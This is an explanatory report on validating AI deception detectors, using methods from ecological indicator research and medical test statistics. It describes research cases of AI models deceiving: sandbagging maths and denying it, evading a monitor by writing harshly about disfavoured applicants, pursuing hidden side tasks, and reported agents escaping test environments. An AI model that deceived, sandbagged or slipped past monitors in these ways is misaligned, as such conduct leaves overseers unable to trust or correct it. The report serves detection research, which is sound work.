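# Validating Cheap Indicators of Hidden AI Model Properties with Methods from Ecology

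## Indicators, hidden properties and what validation means

An indicator is an easily measured signal that people use in place of a property they cannot measure routinely. Ecologists have used indicators for more than a century, such as lichens for air quality and bottom-dwelling invertebrates for the condition of a stream. AI safety teams now want indicators too, because some of the properties they most need to know about, such as how readily a model deceives, are not directly visible. Validation means testing whether an indicator tracks the property it stands for, and under what conditions.

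A mountain stream can turn acidic for short periods during heavy runoff. To record one of these episodes, a field crew has to be there at the right time, but on any ordinary day it can measure the water's acid-neutralizing capacity, which is roughly the amount of acid the water can take up before it turns acidic. *The Statistical Evaluation of Ecological Indicators* (Murtaugh, 1996) uses this as a test case. The indicator is the capacity measured on an ordinary day, and the hidden property is whether the capacity will fall below zero during a runoff event.

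A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text, which is how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Its developer would like to know when it is deceiving a user, but reading the answers is not enough, because a good lie looks like an honest answer. With little computation, the developer can calculate a score from the numbers inside the model while it writes, and treat a high score as a warning.

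The two cases have a similar structure, though the comparison is only an analogy. An acid episode is hard to catch, but an instrument in the water at the right moment records it clearly, whereas no instrument records a model's deception. Unlike a stream, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The thing indicated and the standard of comparison

The acid episode and the deception are hidden properties, meaning things we want to know about a system but cannot measure routinely. Heink and Kowarik (2010), in *What are indicators?*, call the thing to be indicated the "indicandum". Testing an indicator requires a reference standard, which is a measurement of the hidden property itself, made in at least some cases by the best available method. Murtaugh uses the more common name "gold standard" and defines it as the most accurate measurement available, which can still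 be wrong.

In *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species*, Landres, Verner and Thomas (1988) hold that a measure quantifies the factor of interest directly, while an indicator is a surrogate for something too difficult, inconvenient or expensive to measure. Heink and Kowarik looked for a consistent way to tell direct from indirect and found none. Density, for example, is an accepted measurement, yet it is calculated by dividing mass by volume. They conclude that directness lies along a spectrum. This view is also helpful for AI indicators, because it lets researchers quantify how closely a deception score's readings agree with better ones rather than argue about whether the score "really" measures deception.

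### What people use bioindicators for

A bioindicator is a species or group of species whose presence, abundance or state people use to infer an environmental condition. In *The selection, testing and application of terrestrial insects as bioindicators*, McGeoch (1998) sorted insect indicators by use into environmental, ecological and biodiversity indicators. Other authors classify bioindicators a little differently, but most of the literature concerns indicators of pollution, habitat condition or wider biodiversity.

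Pollution is the easiest case because the pollutant acts directly on the organism. Certain lichens disappear where sulphur dioxide pollutes the air, and distressed canaries warned miners of bad air. The inference can still be wrong. Landres and colleagues point to work on vertebrates suggesting that the metal in an animal's tissue may depend on how easily the metal moves through the ecosystem, as well as on how much of it the surroundings contain. An indicator can also reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Niemi and McDonald (2004), in *Application of Ecological Indicators*, contrast the peregrine falcon, whose collapse in the 1950s led researchers to DDT and related chemicals, with amphibians, whose decline raised a similar alarm but did not lead researchers to any single cause.

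Inferring habitat condition takes more steps. A manager counts one species to judge whether a forest or wetland is in good condition for that species, and perhaps for others. But weather, disease, predators and hunting also affect the count, and a migratory bird may be declining because of conditions on its wintering grounds.

Ecologists also use one well-studied group as an indicator of wider biodiversity, assuming that places rich in that group are rich in others. Niemi and McDonald called this assumption largely untested, and the tests they found were discouraging. The California gnatcatcher, a small bird, was a poor indicator for three butterfly species, mainly because it lived almost everywhere in the area studied. In the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States, Lawler and colleagues (2003) compared groups such as birds, fish, mammals and mussels, and found that protecting the habitat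 of any one group did not adequately protect another. A later review, *Terrestrial invertebrates as bioindicators*, concludes that indicator groups are generally unreliable for biodiversity at large but can be useful for tracking the effects of habitat management, which seems about right.

Each use of an indicator therefore needs its own test. Evidence that lichens respond to sulphur dioxide does not support the claim that a wood with many lichens has many beetles. Heink and Kowarik observe that studies often propose the species richness of one group as an indicator of overall biodiversity, but test only whether it correlates with the richness of other groups, leaving out ecological processes and structures. Researchers would make the same mistake if they tested a score only on lies that a model was instructed to tell and then called it a deception detector.

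### Indicators chosen for convenience

The history of wildlife management in the United States is a good argument for requiring a formal test of an indicator, even when experts consider it sensible.

By the 1980s federal regulations required every National Forest to name "management indicator species" and use changes in their numbers to infer how management affected other species. Landres and colleagues examined how agencies chose these indicators. The Fish and Wildlife Service's guidelines allowed arbitrary selection, recommended including species of high public interest, and suggested ranking candidates partly by how much habitat data already existed. One draft forest plan proposed the raccoon as an indicator of riverside habitat. Raccoons thrive on human rubbish and live almost anywhere, so a healthy raccoon population is little evidence that a riverbank is unspoiled. Planners for some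 forests proposed elk, whose numbers depend on hunters and on direct control by the agencies.

Ranking candidate indicators by how much data is available does harm that is harder to notice. A manager may pick a well-documented species that hardly reacts to habitat change over a sensitive one with almost no data. An AI team makes the same choice when it settles on a signal because a labelled data set for it exists.

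Expert theory did not make the practice reliable. Ecologists group species that exploit the same resources into "guilds", and one proposal held that knowing the impact on any member of a guild was enough to know the impact on every other member. Mannan and colleagues (1984) compared the densities of 19 bird species in five guilds between managed forest and undisturbed old growth in northeastern Oregon. In four guilds, the species' densities did not change in parallel, or even consistently in the same direction. The fifth guild, which had only two species, behaved as predicted. Landres and colleagues add a study of Arizona pine forests with similar conclusions, and explain that the theory fails because species that share a food supply can still differ in what limits their numbers.

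An indicator that is cheap to measure once can also be expensive to measure precisely enough to act on. Landres and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a 10% change in pileated woodpecker numbers from one year to the next, with 95% confidence, would cost more than a million dollars a year.

This critique covers only vertebrates and American agencies, and it accepts that using indicators to assess contaminants "seems justified". *Selecting Indicator Species to Monitor Ecological Integrity* (Carignan and Villard, 2002) is more hopeful about indicator species generally, provided that a programme includes many species and selects them mainly on sound quantitative data from the region. But the central complaint has lasted. Niemi and McDonald list four recurring criticisms: users fail to specify the scale in space and time, lack a clear idea of what the indicator indicates, do not integrate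 science with values, and do not validate. Twelve years later, *How do ecologists select and use indicator species to monitor ecological change?* (Siddig, Ellison and colleagues, 2016) still named the lack of justification for choosing any given indicator as a notable criticism.

Two of Landres and colleagues' eight recommendations apply to AI almost word for word. People should use an indicator only when they cannot measure the property directly, and they should treat it as a statistical estimator with known accuracy and precision.

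### Reading a language model

The signals available from a language model need some explanation. As the model processes a text, it represents each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers and recomputes that list through many successive layers. These intermediate numbers are its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns activations into a score by a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

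Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at a chosen layer, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. Researchers label texts "deceptive" or "honest", record the activations that each text produces, and adjust the weights until the deceptive texts score high and the honest ones low. Training builds any systematic mistake in the labels into the weights. Running the trained probe takes very little computation.

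Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a case easy to label when the model plainly states in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. A chain of thought without such signs is weaker evidence, because written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

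Researchers test such signals on model organisms, a term biologists use for species such as fruit flies and mice. In AI, it means a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, such as misbehaving only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, so that they can check whether a detection method finds it.

Deception and capability are both hidden properties of interest. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. A model's capability overhang is the gap between what it shows in ordinary use or testing and what it can do after thorough elicitation. Some of that gap may be unintentional, and some may come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test and so involves deception as well as capability.

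### A false statement, a deception and a propensity to deceive

"Deception" can refer to three different targets, and an indicator that works for one may be useless for another.

A false statement may be an honest error. A model will get events after its training data end wrong, and Smith and colleagues would not expect any detector to find such errors from the model's internals. They consider known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite, a more promising target. But a known falsehood need not deceive anyone, as in fiction or acting, and carefully chosen true statements can mislead.

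Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would play differently against an opponent who believed something else. Only the poker player's deception is strategic. A model that some researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably closer to the opossum, in that the name triggers a trained response and the model has no aim of making Alice believe anything in particular. One transcript rarely shows which kind of deception is present, so an experimenter has to change the circumstances, especially what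 the listener appears to believe, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

Deception propensity belongs to the model and not to any one answer. It is how often the model deceives across a stated range of situations, which one can write as

D = Σ q(s) · P(deceives | s)

where s runs over the kinds of situation and q(s) is the share of each in the range. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of customer-service exchanges and 30% of negotiations. If negotiations make up a tenth of its work, D is 4.8%. If they make up half, D is 16%, with the model unchanged. A figure for propensity means nothing until someone has stated the mix.

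Researchers confuse these targets in practice. The MASK benchmark, a set of test scenarios that press a model to contradict what it knows, was presented as a measure of a model's propensity to lie, but others have since used it to evaluate deception detection. Smith and colleagues find this understandable, since the benchmark labels each example, but they doubt that the labels identify strategic deception. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would count that reply as dishonest, but it is much less clear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

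### The questions a validation has to answer

Ecologists have turned their criticisms of indicators into procedures. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, adopted fifteen guidelines for judging a candidate indicator, grouped into four phases: conceptual relevance, feasibility, variability of response, and interpretation and utility. Six questions are enough for this report.

| Question | For the stream | For the probe |
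|---|---|---|
| Against what? | The lowest capacity during an actual runoff event | Separate, better evidence that the model deceived, or of how often it does |
| How strongly? | How well the ordinary reading separates streams that turn acidic from streams that do not | How well the score separates deceptive from honest answers |
| On independent cases? | Streams that played no part in choosing the cutoff | Scenarios and models that played no part in training the probe |
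| In which settings? | Regions with other soils and other weather | Other tasks, other models, other kinds of deception |
| For how long? | After the acidity of the rain has changed | After the developer has trained the model further |
| For which decision? | Which streams to survey closely | Which answers a person should review, or whether to release the model |

The order of these questions matters. If the reference standard is wrong, a strong association with it shows only that the indicator tracks the wrong thing, and testing on new cases with the same faulty labels won't reveal the mistake. Answering the question about settings requires a unit of comparison. Ecologists use the site, a sampled place. The nearest equivalent for AI is one setting of use, defined by the model, the task, the type of deception and how the test is set up. This equivalence is a proposal, not established usage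 among AI researchers.

AI researchers have studied several of these questions separately. Smith and colleagues work mostly on the first, and argue that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. No published study appears to have addressed all six questions for a single AI indicator.

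## Finding a trusted measurement to test the indicator against

To test whether a stream's ordinary chemistry warns of acid episodes, Murtaugh needed waters where the worst conditions had already been measured. Field crews had done this for 87 lakes and streams in Pennsylvania and New York, and found that acid-neutralizing capacity had dropped below zero in 52 of them. The indicator's sensitivity is the share of those 52 that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other 35 that it leaves unflagged, so neither can be calculated without the field measurements.

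Ecologists can usually get such a reference standard by spending more. They can sample the water to check a satellite's estimate of the plant pigment in it, or survey many groups of species at a few sites before relying on butterfly counts alone. These measurements have errors, but they don't depend on the indicator, and a bigger budget generally improves them.

Deception researchers mostly have no such option. Smith and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors, and they trace it to the need to know what a model believes. In their view, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts its behavior. Someone observing an animal can assume it is hungry or afraid and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. In plain conversation, the model also takes no actions that an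 observer could compare with its statements, so if it asserts something and later asserts the opposite, the observer can't tell from the statements alone which one it believes.

### Why deception labels are doubtful

A false or misleading text may come from a plan or from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which conveyed the information without triggering the monitor. It may have been concealing something on purpose, or training may only have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the task was so narrow,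 but they do not claim to know. Planned and habitual deception may have little in common inside the model, so a detector could catch only the planned kind. Its score on a test set containing both would then depend mostly on the proportion of each.

Role-play raises the same doubt as the secret service scene, because the model may be writing fiction without trying to mislead the user. Assistants tend not to lie, so experimenters often put them in a story. In one common scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, it has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the prompts of the MASK benchmark in real use. All except Gemma, the smallest, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked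 to guess who had written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI researcher. These answers don't prove that the models had doubts while playing along, since asking about realism makes a model consider it, but they do mean that experimenters can't simply assume a model believed the scene was real.

A wrong answer that looks like a lie is sometimes a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. An early version of a test in Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, paired a multiple-choice question about viruses with a statement that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The model had to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, which looks like deception if the model knows the right one, but it then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a deceptive model would have reason to hide. Smith and colleagues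 suggest that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give one letter. They also allow that the model may have meant to deceive the user but lacked the skill to conceal it.

The hardest doubt to remove is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. When they later told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. After a MASK prompt, it almost always responded to the same request by identifying itself as Gemini. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. That control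 doesn't seem decisive, since an obedient model would also stop pretending when told to. Either way, the result casts doubt on the usual labelling method, which is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and label a changed answer a lie. This method assumes that the model's belief stayed the same when the prompt changed.

### Changing what the model believes about its audience

Smith and colleagues recommend distinguishing a plan from a habit by varying what the listener appears to believe. For example, if a dog whines to go out and then only plays in the garden, its owner can look clearly sceptical the next time it whines. If the dog whines just the same, it has probably learned that whining gets it let out.

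With a language model the experimenter can rewrite the scene and run it many times. In the trading scenario, for example, one version could leave the manager ignorant of the tip, and another could mention that the manager has already read it. Everything else stays the same, and the experimenter compares how often the model denies having inside information:

difference = P(denies | manager does not know) − P(denies | manager knows)

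A denial is useless against a manager who has the message, so a model that lies to mislead the manager should deny less often in the second version. If the denials are a trained reflex, the model should deny about equally often in both. Further versions could change what the manager will do with the answer or how easily the manager could check it.

This is the best test available, but it has two weaknesses. The added sentence may change more than the model's view of the manager, for instance by making the whole story less believable. The model could also have learned a somewhat more complex reflex, triggered by phrases about what people know. Using several differently worded versions would reduce both problems but not eliminate them. The test also takes many runs per scenario, so it suits a small set of carefully studied cases better than a training set with many thousands of examples.

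### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways to avoid these problems and judged all of them useful but none sufficient. Researchers have since tried several of them.

Researchers can ignore intent and look only for known falsehoods, which are easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector for them could also help someone question the model after a task and check its answers. However, the doubts about reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs still apply, because calling a falsehood "known" is a claim about what the model believes.

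Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give the most explicit version of this approach. They credit a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once the experimenter removes a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model's training could only have succeeded by instilling it. Their training set of 163,016 transcripts relies on the first criterion, as when a model misreports a result that appears earlier in the same conversation. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's verdicts as the truth. But a careful reader could catch these lies without access to the model's internals, so the most trustworthy labels cover the cases where a detector is least needed.

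Researchers still have to decide whether false statements made in role-play count as lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model's default assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. The paper defends this choice on safety grounds, since the user receives the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean the other way in one case. They trained a model to promote a fictional company only to paying customers. When it denied this goal to a free user, they suggested that the character active at the time might "believe" the denial. Both choices are defensible, but a detector that is right under one can be wrong under the other,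 so readers need to know which definition produced the labels to interpret a failure rate.

Testing an indicator only against known falsehoods also misses deception by true statements. Smith and colleagues had suggested that detecting known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. Berger (2026) disputes this in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, and gave models misleading but true answers to choose from. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a model could reply that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. Two of the three small models tested could pick such answers on request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain true and false sentences flagged 84% of lies, 54% of misleading truths and 23% of honest answers. Training the probe on dialogues narrowed the gap, so the problem may be partly fixable.

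*Labels from the chain of thought.* A model can deceive without stating its intention in the transcript. Labelling every transcript without a stated intention as honest mislabels these silent deceptions, and a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would then look perfect. Smith and colleagues also expect silent deception to become easier as models do more reasoning without writing it down, learn to encode what they write, or stop reasoning in ordinary language.

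Researchers can try to train a belief into a model using invented documents in which some claim is true, and then study what happens when the model denies the claim. This training changes what the model does, but researchers still have to establish whether the model has acquired the belief. Smith and colleagues point to work in which such training only sometimes implanted a belief, and worked less well for implausible claims. Teaching the model to hide the belief makes it even harder to confirm, because it removes the behaviour that would have been evidence for it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model's belief about the user's gender can show up in a translation even if the model denies having it.

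Catching an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) doing one thing and reporting another is better evidence of deception than finding two conflicting statements. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. Possible examples are less scarce now. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and attempted to mislead people. Real incidents are still hard to label because they have more possible explanations than a designed experiment and no planned comparison case.

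A detector built on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that somebody has to demonstrate it before a company pauses a release because of a detector's reading, and that this requires the missing examples of strategic lies.

### The circularity

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that to show a test case is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which is already a form of lie detection. So they can build test cases only from lies that some existing method can expose in at least one setting.

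A little arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Suppose researchers can verify a share v of all lies, and a new detector catches 90% of those. Its sensitivity to lies in general is

Se = v × 0.90 + (1 − v) × Se(unverifiable)

If v is 60%, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94, depending on how well the detector works on lies that nobody can confirm. In practice, v is also unknown. A field crew that only visited streams near roads would have a similar gap in its data, but it could fill that gap by visiting streams farther from roads.

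Researchers can make the test less circular by verifying a belief in one setting and testing the detector in another. Cooney and colleagues did this with models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers contradicted. This is progress, though they note that lies that one method can expose may also be easier for others to expose. Their safeguards are to avoid lies that might be reflexes, check that the belief persists across several contexts, and avoid suggesting the belief while checking for it.

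When a detector and a label disagree, it can be unclear which is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on a model that Cooney and colleagues had trained to underperform ("sandbag") on maths questions in English and to deny doing so. The probe scored a random false denial above a random honest one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that without the example the model may not have believed it was a sandbagger, in which case its denials were honest and the labels were wrong.

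They may well be right. Some of their evidence comes from activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, but these take the same activations as input as the probe does. The model did reason about sandbagging on nearly all the unfamiliar maths problems that Cooney and colleagues gave it, but it could know this while doing maths and still not recall it when asked in the abstract. More generally, if researchers can overrule the reference standard whenever the indicator contradicts it, the indicator cannot fail, so they should decide before the test what evidence would count against a label.

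### What wrong labels do to a result

Label errors in this field are common enough to matter. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key for the biological-weapon questions and, after spot checks by hand, concluded that roughly a third of the questions may have faulty answers. In the Liars' Bench transcripts built on these questions, the model's results conflicted with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of its labels changed on review.

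Some labels are wrong because they record something other than the model's behaviour. For example, some probes are trained on labels that record whether the instruction was deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes did not consistently rank lies above honest replies, and that they could still distinguish deceptive instructions from others when the replies contained no claim that could be a lie. Labels can also be wrong because they cover too little of the reply. In a scenario from the MASK benchmark about a church with a rodent problem, the model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, then invented reassuring details. The benchmark counted the reply as honest because it checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge.

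Errors in the labels can greatly distort a detector's measured score. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 answers are deceptive, that the detector has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and that the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Suppose also that the errors are independent given the truth, so that among the deceptive answers, and separately among the honest ones, the detector is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the label is correct.

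| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deceptive answers | 900, of which the detector flags 855 | 100, of which it flags 95 |
| 9,000 honest answers | 900, of which it flags 45 | 8,100, of which it flags 405 |
| All answers | 1,800, of which it flags 900 | 8,200, of which it flags 500 |

A researcher who trusts the labels sees only the bottom row. The detector flags 900 of the 1,800 answers labeled deceptive, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.50, and an excellent detector seems to miss half of all deception. It does not flag 7,700 of the other 8,200 answers, so its apparent specificity is 0.94.

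The sensitivity figure is even less informative than it looks, because a perfect detector and a coin toss would also score 0.50. The perfect detector would flag only the 900 truly deceptive answers among the 1,800 labeled deceptive. The other 900 are honest answers labeled by mistake, since honest answers are so common that a 10% error rate among them produces as many false "deceptive" labels as there are correct ones. In a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, the same labeling method would give the perfect detector an apparent sensitivity of 0.86. The problem is therefore easy to miss in balanced test sets but becomes severe when researchers label ordinary usage, where deception is presumably rare.

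Errors that the detector shares with the labels have the opposite effect, making it look better than it is. Suppose a team labels its data with a language-model judge and then tests the same judge as a detector. The judge will score 1.00 on both sensitivity and specificity even if its true values are 0.90, so it will outscore the better detector in the table. Smith and colleagues raise this objection to relabelling MASK with a judge. A milder form of the problem affects the results of Cooney and colleagues. On their specially trained models, a judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, against 0.50 to 0.65 for the other detectors. They warn that this is partly an artefact, because they had used the chain of thought to decide which cases counted as lies.

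### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know how often the labels err, they can undo some of the damage. The share of answers labelled deceptive, p, combines correct labels and false alarms. With π for the base rate, and Se and Sp for the labels' sensitivity and specificity,

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. Murtaugh recommends it to ecologists for some applications. In the example p is 0.18, so π = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, the true base rate. The formula corrects the total, but it can't be used to tell which of the 1,800 labels are wrong.

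Similar reasoning recovers the detector's accuracy. Once the base rate and the labels' error rates are known, so is the make-up of each column in the table. Writing Se for the detector's sensitivity this time and f for its false-positive rate, the flagged totals give two equations:

900·Se + 900·f = 900

100·Se + 8,100·f = 500

Their solution is Se = 0.95 and f = 0.05, which are the correct values. Unlike the base-rate correction, this step relies on the independence assumption.

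When deception is rare, both corrections are sensitive to small errors in the labels' assumed specificity. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimated base rate would fall from 10% to 4%. At 0.95, it would rise to about 15%. Researchers therefore need to measure specificity accurately, using a better standard than the labels. For AI, they could run the full audience experiments on a small random sample of cases and use the results to estimate the labels' error rates. Any remaining doubt about the experiments would also apply to those estimates.

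### Estimating error rates without a reference

Medical statisticians often face diseases that have no perfect test. For these they can use a latent class model, which doesn't treat any test as the truth. The model assumes that each case belongs to one of two unseen classes, such as infected and uninfected, and estimates the base rate and error rates that best fit the pattern of agreement and disagreement among several imperfect tests.

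The method works because, if errors are independent given the truth, two tests agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. For tests A and B the covariance of their results, which measures this excess agreement, is

cov(A, B) = π(1 − π)(Se_A + Sp_A − 1)(Se_B + Sp_B − 1)

Three tests can produce eight patterns of results. Their shares sum to one, so the data supply seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if they are applied in two populations with different base rates and have the same error rates in both. That gives six free numbers and six unknowns. An AI team might try this with two detectors on two kinds of task, though it would have to show that the detectors' error rates are the same on both.

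Latent class estimates can be badly wrong when the detectors' errors are not independent. Suppose a team uses two probes that make identical mistakes, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and an unrelated third detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The base rate is again 10%. Because the two probes always agree, the latent class model estimates that both are perfect, that the base rate is 18%, and that the third detector's sensitivity is 0.50. This is the faulty-label problem again, because the third detector is in effect scored against the probes' labels, including their shared errors.

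Deception detectors are likely to share errors because researchers train them on the same data sets and they can respond to the same features of a text. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, tested existing probes on honest passages containing sarcasm or recited falsehoods and often got false alarms. A language-model judge could also mistake these passages for deception. Combining a probe, a judge and a behavioural experiment would be safer than combining three probes, but the three methods could still share errors.

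Statisticians can add terms for dependence between tests, but the model soon has more unknowns than the data can determine. With three tests, adding two such terms for each pair brings the unknowns to thirteen, while the data provide only seven independent numbers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* addresses this problem in an example about colorectal cancer by using medical knowledge, assuming among other things that a recorded cancer diagnosis is never a false positive. The closest equivalent in AI may be an explicit statement of deceptive intent in the chain of thought, which could serve as a reference with few false positives and an unknown number of misses. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, warn that different assumptions about dependence can lead to inconsistent accuracy estimates, and that researchers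 rarely check the assumptions thoroughly.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out that the tests must also measure the same condition. A truth probe, a judge of intent and a search for confessions in the chain of thought measure three different things, and the class that best explains their agreement may not correspond to any of the three. No published study appears to have used these corrections to score a deception detector, so using them here is a proposal.

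Smith and colleagues suggest a test that avoids labelling individual cases. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them is given the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. But it might only be learning the game, for instance by recognising who has the role that rewards lying, so the test should extend to other games. Smith and colleagues also found that current models struggled to lie without writing out their reasoning, and a player that could read its opponent's reasoning would have little need for a detector.

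### Settling for harmful behaviour

One reply is that nobody needs to know what a model believes, because a detector is useful if it catches models that do harm, and harm is easier to observe than belief. Smith and colleagues grant that targeting behaviour alone might be more fruitful in practice. Cooney and colleagues call a version of this the "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among many and may pick up general misbehaviour instead of lying. Their "strong hope" is a detector that supports confident claims about belief, such as a 95% probability that a model does not think it has a certain goal.

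The reply is convincing for monitoring agents at work, where the labels are about as close to stream chemistry measurements as AI labels come. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a main task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not requested. A language-model judge then marked which steps served which task. The judge can make mistakes, but the experimenters knew which runs contained a side task and could inspect the agents' actions.

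The reply is weaker when the behaviour looks the same whether or not the model has the hidden property. A model that fails a test on purpose and one that cannot do better may give identical answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and no label based on the wording of the denial could distinguish them. Berger adds that deception succeeds only if nobody recognises it, so behavioural labels will tend to miss the successful cases. Cooney and colleagues note that even an openly harmful act may be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas knowing that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such acts.

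Testing an indicator against what a model believes is also not enough, because a model could pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would not detect that goal. A developer can reasonably validate a monitor against harmful actions and use it to stop them, but the result is not evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

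## Measuring how well the signal separates the cases

Once researchers have cases with labels they trust, they can measure how closely an indicator matches the labels. Ecologists who compare species across habitats often use an index called IndVal, which is easy to calculate and comes with a good test of whether a result could be due to chance. Murtaugh instead recommends sensitivity, specificity and related measures from medicine and signal detection, which AI researchers also use. An AI team could use both approaches, but it needs measures like sensitivity and specificity to work out how likely a flagged case is to have the hidden property when that property is rare.

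### The indicator value index

Dufrêne and Legendre (1997), in *Species assemblages and indicator species*, introduced IndVal and tried it on a large data set of ground beetles from open habitats in Belgium. The ecologist first sorts the sites into groups, such as grazed and ungrazed. For each species and each group, the index is the product of two shares:

A = mean abundance in the group / sum of the mean abundances in all groups

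B = sites in the group where the species occurs / all sites in the group

IndVal = A × B

A is 1 if the species occurs only in the group, and B is 1 if it occurs at every site in the group. IndVal is the product of A and B, so it reaches its maximum of 1 only when both are 1. Published values can look inconsistent because some authors multiply the product by 100 and some software reports its square root.

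An ecologist who has recorded only presence or absence can still calculate the index by defining A as the share of the species' sites that lie in the group. This seems to change the results little. *ISA*, Bakker's textbook chapter on the method, describes 206 comparisons, each for one plant species at one location, and the two versions of the index picked the same grazing treatment in 94% of them.

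The presence-absence version suits an AI flag, which is either on or off. Using IndVal this way is a proposal, since AI researchers do not appear to have tried it. Suppose a team has 20 models that it knows to be deceptive and 20 that it knows to be honest, and a probe gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deceptive models | 18 | 2 |
| 20 honest models | 6 | 14 |

Of the 24 flagged models, 18 are deceptive, so A = 18/24 = 0.75. The probe flags 18 of the 20 deceptive models, so B = 0.90. IndVal is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675.

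The usual rule of thumb, which Bakker traces to Dufrêne and Legendre, is that an IndVal above 0.25 marks a strong indicator. That threshold is far too lenient for two groups of equal size. A flag that went off for all 40 models would have A = 0.5 and B = 1, giving an IndVal of 0.5 even though it doesn't distinguish the groups, and a flag set by coin toss would score about 0.25.

Two signals can also have nearly the same product but be useful for different purposes. In *Indicator species analysis*, De Cáceres (2025) analyzes data on 33 plant species at 41 sites on an Australian floodplain. The plant coded Ludads has A = 1.00 and B = 0.82, so it grows only in its own group of sites but is missing from some of them. The plant coded Pancam has A = 0.83 and B = 1.00, so it grows at every site in its group and at a few outside. Their IndVals are almost equal, but finding Ludads is good evidence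 that a site belongs to the group, while failing to find Pancam is good evidence that it does not. An AI team should therefore report A and B separately, because it would want to find a signal like Ludads before accusing a model of deception, and to find a signal like Pancam absent before clearing one.

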